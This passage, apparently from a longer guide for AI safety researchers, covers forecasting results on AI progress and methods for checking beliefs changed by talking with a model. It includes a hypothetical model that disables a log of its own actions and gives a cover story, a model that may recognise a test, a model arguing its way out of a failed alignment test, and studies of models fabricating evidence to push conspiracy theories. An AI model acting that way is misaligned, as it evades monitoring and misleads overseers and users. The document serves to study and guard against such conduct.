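Both sides of the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

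The experts did better on the Olympiad question but worse on the cost of green hydrogen, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. More importantly for the original dispute, forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A forecaster who was right about the Olympiad therefore isn't clearly more likely to be right about the year 2100.

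Progress in mathematics also surprised people outside the tournament. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054 (cited in Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

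One possible crux from 2023 was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%. Whether or not the recent results meet the question's exact terms, neither group had expected such an event to change its estimate of the risk much. The sceptics said they would put the risk at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the concerned group said 20% and about 24%. An event can surprise both groups without helping to settle their dispute, so they have to look for a crux before they run the test.

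Experts and superforecasters have since moved closer together on AI's importance. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a separate panel run by the institute, which rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. Nobody had organised a debate between the two groups, so events probably brought them closer than argument had in 2023.

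The newer surveys use different people and questions, which makes it harder to say whether the groups have converged on catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid, that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. These estimates are well below those of the concerned group of 2023, whose members the institute had picked for their strong views. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a smaller AI disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, at 70% against 62%. The forecasts about METR's possible finding on self-copying models may not resolve until the end of 2030.

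### When opponents don't change their minds

One objection to adversarial collaboration is that opponents rarely change their minds. Hertwig and Kahneman each conceded some points but kept their main positions, both theories of consciousness kept their supporters, and the forecasters changed their forecasts very little after eight weeks. A team that expects the results to change a persuaded researcher's mind will probably be disappointed.

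Arithmetic partly explains this. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because their average future estimate would then exceed their current one. So no test looks likely to move them much. The same applies to a researcher whom a model has made 99% sure that it is harmless. Their colleagues should find out how sure they are before spending two weeks on an experiment.

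Mellers and colleagues reply that a collaboration should be judged by whether it produces surprising results, useful discussion and new hypotheses to test, rather than by whether the participants agree. Readers can also draw conclusions that the participants resist, and the Linda experiments were clear enough for outside researchers to repeat 20 years later. This reply is convincing for the Linda dispute and Cogitate, though less so for AI risk, where readers learned a lot about why the two sides disagreed but must wait years for the most useful evidence. Nobody seems to have measured whether readers of adversarial collaborations end up with more accurate beliefs than readers of ordinary debates.

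In a research team, the most important reader is whoever decides what to do with the model. That person can compare the result with what each side said beforehand. If a researcher wrote that a certain result would lower their confidence from 80% to 40%, but stays at 80% after getting it, the decision-maker has good reason to give their view less weight. An assigned critic can point out weaknesses in the researcher's reasoning, but a researcher can dismiss a critic more easily than terms they wrote themselves.

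### A dispute about a model's motives

Suppose a model switched off a log of its own actions and told an interviewer that it did so to save disk space. The interviewer now thinks there is only a 20% chance that the model was avoiding monitoring. A colleague who has seen the files but not the conversation puts the chance at 70%.

The interviewer and the colleague start by restating each other's views and discover a misunderstanding. The interviewer thought the colleague was accusing the model of a long-term plan to escape control, but the colleague meant only that the model is more likely to disable a log if the log records its actions. They agree to test the narrower claim. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the same danger with the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" A person who fears AI may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic imagines something that barely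 meets the definition. They will then seem to disagree about evidence because they are picturing different events.

The arbiter sets up a few hundred runs of an ordinary coding task with two logs of equal size, one recording the model's actions and the other the server's temperature. The disk is nearly full in half the runs and nearly empty in the rest. If the model switches logs off only to save space, it should treat the two alike, and should usually leave both running when there is plenty of room. The researchers agree that the model has "singled out" the log of its actions if it switches that log off at least 20 percentage points more often than the other.

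They also agree that the model would single out its log with 70% probability if it was avoiding monitoring and 10% if it wasn't. They don't go higher than 70% because a model that recognises the test might leave both logs alone.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Interviewer, starting at 0.20 | Colleague, starting at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model singles out its own log | 7 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| It does not | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

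The two collaborators will still disagree whatever happens, but by less than before, and their estimates of the probability that the model was avoiding monitoring will be on the same side of 50%. If the team has decided to restrict the model's access when that explanation is the more likely one, both will recommend the same action. Collaborators can often agree on an action in this way while their estimates still differ.

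Both researchers might be wrong. The model could have learned from human programmers' code to switch off activity logs, and so single out its own log without trying to hide anything. A collaboration can test more than two explanations. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two pre-registered studies of 6,181 people that tested three rival hypotheses about politics and willingness to update beliefs. The arbiter could add a third log that records another program's activity. If the model switches that log off as often as its own, habit becomes a better explanation than avoiding monitoring. Either researcher could also propose this test as their extra experiment after seeing the first results.

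The model under dispute should have no part in designing the study, as with the independent rerun of a failed test. An assistant built on a different model could still save a small team a lot of work. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, reports using AI to help opposing scientists.

The method works here because the researchers found a motive that predicts different behaviour. The claim that a model suffers when developers retrain it may not be testable in this way. Even in the Cogitate study, where participants could say what they saw, the results did not rule out either theory. Two researchers who disagree about a model's experiences could still complete the first step by writing a joint statement of where they differ.

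## Deciding afterwards whether a changed belief should stand

Most changes of mind after an interview with a model never lead to a dispute, and few are important enough to justify a joint experiment. Someone still has to decide whether the new belief should stand, and the researcher and their partner can do this in a short review. The review is most useful when the researcher wants to act on the belief.

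### A review in six steps

1. The researcher writes out the argument for the new belief without the system's help and without rereading the conversation.
2. They list everything they have learned since writing the belief record, and where each item came from.
3. They check the facts outside the conversation, including at least one that the system didn't mention.
4. An unexposed colleague judges the bare argument.
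5. The researcher waits until an agreed date, with no further contact on the question.
6. They estimate the probability again, starting from the figure in the record.

A researcher can quickly test whether an argument had much substance by writing it out. A case that seemed overwhelming in conversation may take only two sentences to write down, and a researcher who can't reconstruct it shouldn't act on it. Being able to reconstruct it is much weaker evidence that the new belief should stand, because analysts in the Anthropic trial readily repeated the agent's reasons as their own.

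The list should have one column for what the model said and a second for what someone has seen. "The grader scores refusals as failures" goes in the first column if only the model has said so, and in the second if the researcher has opened the file and seen it. All the claims in the first column together get the single likelihood ratio that the researcher recorded for the conversation, however many there are.

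A full review needs several people, because the colleague who reads the argument has been exposed to it and can't also audit the test or be the team member who stays away from the model. A small team might reserve full reviews for beliefs that affect a safety report or a model's access.

### Why the researcher's own account is weak evidence

People are not very good at saying what changed their minds, so asking the researcher would be quicker but less reliable. Wolfe and Williams found that students underestimated how far a text had moved them, and they discuss a theory that may explain why. In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people work out their past opinion from their present one, using a general assumption about whether such opinions change. Someone who thinks their views are stable would conclude that they have always thought roughly what they think now.

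People's explanations may be no more reliable than their memories. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed people on political issues during a Swedish election campaign, used sleight of hand to switch some of their answers to the opposing side, and asked them to explain their views. People noticed no more than 22% of the switched answers, and many therefore explained opinions they had never expressed.

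Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the same trick in Argentina. Unlike in Sweden, it didn't change how people intended to vote. People were also less confident in the switched answers, even when they hadn't noticed the switch. A partner may therefore learn more by asking how sure the researcher is of each reason than by asking for the reasons alone.

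AI can also change opinions without appearing to argue. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to continue their text. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most people didn't notice the bias or its influence. One of the researchers told Scientific American that warning people beforehand or afterwards didn't help. Warnings did make AI conversations less persuasive in other experiments, so perhaps people don't see a suggested phrase as something to resist. Researchers should turn off such suggestions when they write out the argument.

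The researcher's account is still worth having, mainly as a list of things to check.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, provided good early evidence that a model can change someone's mind for the better, though a partner who hears about such a change may assume it was for the worse. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

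Compared with the control group, belief fell by 16.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. In the first, the effect showed no sign of fading two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true and the other as misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. The model didn't clearly reduce their belief, which is encouraging, but they were too few to show much.

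*Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that Costello and colleagues found they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and still show that belief fell by about 20% and stayed lower for two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

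Members of the original team have also extended the method. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Their confidence in those claims fell, most of all among those who had been surest. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report a similar effect. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people in which the effect held up in most of the eight versions of the conversation.

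A team that rejected every belief acquired from a model would have rejected these corrections too.

### The same method used to promote falsehoods

The method can also raise belief in conspiracy theories, as the experiments with GPT-4o showed. In the same 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

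A change in belief doesn't reliably show whether the conversation was honest. In the first GPT-4o experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Since nearly all the theories were false, a shift that large gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favour of the new belief being accurate. That is slight evidence, and it comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

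A belief that lasts isn't necessarily sound. The corrected beliefs in the 2024 experiment lasted two months, but nobody knows how long the false ones would have lasted, because the researchers rightly corrected them immediately after the conversation.

Waiting does seem to weaken changed opinions on political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the UK AISI experiments on 707 political positions. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. If the effect faded at a constant rate, about two-thirds of it would have remained after two weeks. The later study, which followed up at 5 to 10 months, suggested that more would remain.

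A four-week wait might therefore remove more than half of a shift that came from the conversation alone. It could also weaken a justified belief, so the researcher should reread the list of evidence, but not the conversation, before making the final estimate.

### When persuasiveness costs accuracy

The more convincing a conversation is, the more checking it may need. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims. The most effective instruction, to rely on facts and evidence, made models 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. But it made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

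The researchers also estimated what would happen with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and information about the user.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

This works out at about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and six or seven in the most persuasive kind.

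The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy and persuasiveness also don't always conflict, since training models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made them more accurate without any clear effect on persuasiveness.

Costello and colleagues found that belief rose by about 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting conspiracy theories. The partner should therefore ask what the model left out as well as what it got wrong.

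### Judging an argument with its source hidden

Partners have biases too, and one who distrusts the model may reject a sound argument because it came from the model. Some physicists guard against a related bias, the tendency to search hard for errors when a result looks wrong and stop searching once it looks right. They use blind analysis, in which they alter the data so that they don't know the real result until the analysis is mostly complete (Stanford News, 2015).

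UBC's *Blind Analyses* lecture slides give an example from the early 1930s, when the physicist Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on an angle in his apparatus. He completed the analysis using a nominal angle of 340 degrees, and only then measured the true angle and put it into the formula. During the analysis, he couldn't adjust his work towards the expected answer because he didn't know what answer it would give.

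The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) called for more sciences to use blind analysis. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, which argues for using it in psychology, points out that it takes at least two people, one to hide the data and another to plan the analysis.

A team can divide the review of an argument in the same way. The researcher restates the argument in about 200 words of their own, so that the model's style doesn't reveal its source. The partner writes an equally long case for the opposite conclusion and gives both to a colleague who hasn't been exposed to the model's argument, without saying where they came from or which one the researcher believes.

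The colleague records a probability before and after reading the researcher's summary of the argument. Suppose the colleague moves from 0.25 to 0.35, while the researcher moved from 0.25 to 0.80. These changes imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for the argument as the colleague read it, and 12 for the conversation the researcher had. Either the researcher left something important out of the summary, or much of their change of mind came from something other than the argument.

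Hiding the source prevents prejudice against the model, but it doesn't protect the colleague from a misleading argument. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a pre-registered experiment with 955 people that tested whether the effect of such conversations depends on the persuader being an AI. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that beliefs changed regardless of whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. A selective argument will probably be just as persuasive without a label, so the colleague also needs the opposing case and a chance to say which facts they would check.

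A team can make its tests blind too. In the worked case, someone could mix the model's answers from the rerun with answers from another model that passed the original test. The grader would decide how to score both sets before learning which model wrote which answers.

### How the worked case ends

In the worked case, a model failed an alignment test, and the researcher gave a probability of 0.25 that a defect in the test was responsible. After hearing the model's explanation, the researcher raised that probability to 0.80. Judging by the record, the argument alone justifies raising it only to about 0.29.

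The partner reads the record first, then asks what other new information there is. The researcher lists four points, all from the model. The researcher says the argument was unusually good, which may be true, but they had also predicted that they would probably find the model's argument convincing even if the test was sound. The team therefore uses 0.29 and keeps the failure in the safety report, and a colleague starts the independent rerun.

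The researcher had also promised to ask for an early audit on reaching 0.60, and points out that 0.80 is higher. The rule was careless because it didn't require the figure to come from the evidence listed in the record. The partner decides that the figure must come from that evidence. Starting the audit early would have done little harm, but the same loophole in a rule about the model's access could have been serious.

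The model fails the rerun, and the agreed likelihood ratio of 0.25 lowers the probability that the test is defective to about 0.09. The team treats the failure as genuine when it makes decisions about the model. The audit goes ahead on its original date and is still worth doing, because the test would turn out to be defective in about one such case in eleven.

If the model instead passes the rerun, the probability that the test was unsound rises to about 62%, so the audit starts early. The failure stays in the report, with a note about the rerun, because there is still a 38% chance that the test was sound.

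| Stage | Probability by the record | If the researcher starts from 0.80 | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the interview | 0.29 | 0.80 | Keeps the failure in the report and starts the rerun |
| The rerun fails | 0.09 | 0.50 | Treats the failure as genuine and audits on the original date |
| The rerun passes | 0.62 | 0.94 | Starts the audit early and keeps the failure in the report until it ends |

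The third column shows why the final estimate should start from the record. A researcher who applied the failed rerun to their own figure of 0.80 would end up at 0.50. They would feel they had taken the failure seriously, but would still be giving the conversation ten times the weight they had agreed to.

If the audit finds that the grading program scored refusals as failures, the changed belief stands and the team corrects the report. The researcher was right about the test, although 0.80 was too high given what they knew after the interview. If the audit finds no defect, the failure stays in the report and the researcher should give up the belief, even if the model's explanation still sounds good.

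### Signs that the practice is failing

A team can go through all these steps without getting much protection.

| Problem | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Vague claims | Two colleagues disagree about whether a given result would make the claim false |
| Rewritten records | The file no longer matches the partner's copy or the published hash |
| Skipped reviews | The numbered list contains records whose review date has passed without a review |
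| Every change rejected | Audits keep confirming beliefs that the team rejected |
| Limits too loose | Every change passes, including some that later prove wrong |

Rewriting a record can affect the researcher's memory as well as the file. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers secretly altered some of people's answers to a questionnaire. When people didn't notice an alteration, their answer on a later memory test changed in the same direction 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers.

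A team can still correct honest mistakes if it keeps the old version. When Costello and colleagues corrected their data, they included hashes for the files in the correction and kept the 2024 original in the public version history.

A single review can't show whether a team is too strict or too lenient, so someone needs to track the results across many reviews. Suppose a team reviews 20 changed beliefs in a year and gives each a probability of 0.20. Audits should confirm about four of them, so if they confirm 11, the team is rejecting too many. If the team gives each belief 0.80 and audits confirm only nine instead of about 16, its limits are too loose. A rule such as "I will not go above 0.95 without a check" is probably too loose from the start, because a researcher at 0.90 will already act much as if the claim were true.

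Counting doesn't work for claims that nobody can audit, such as those about a model's experiences. For these, the partner could warn everyone that there will be tests, then occasionally submit an argument with a known flaw for review. The partner should also submit some sound arguments, or a team that rejects everything will get a perfect score.
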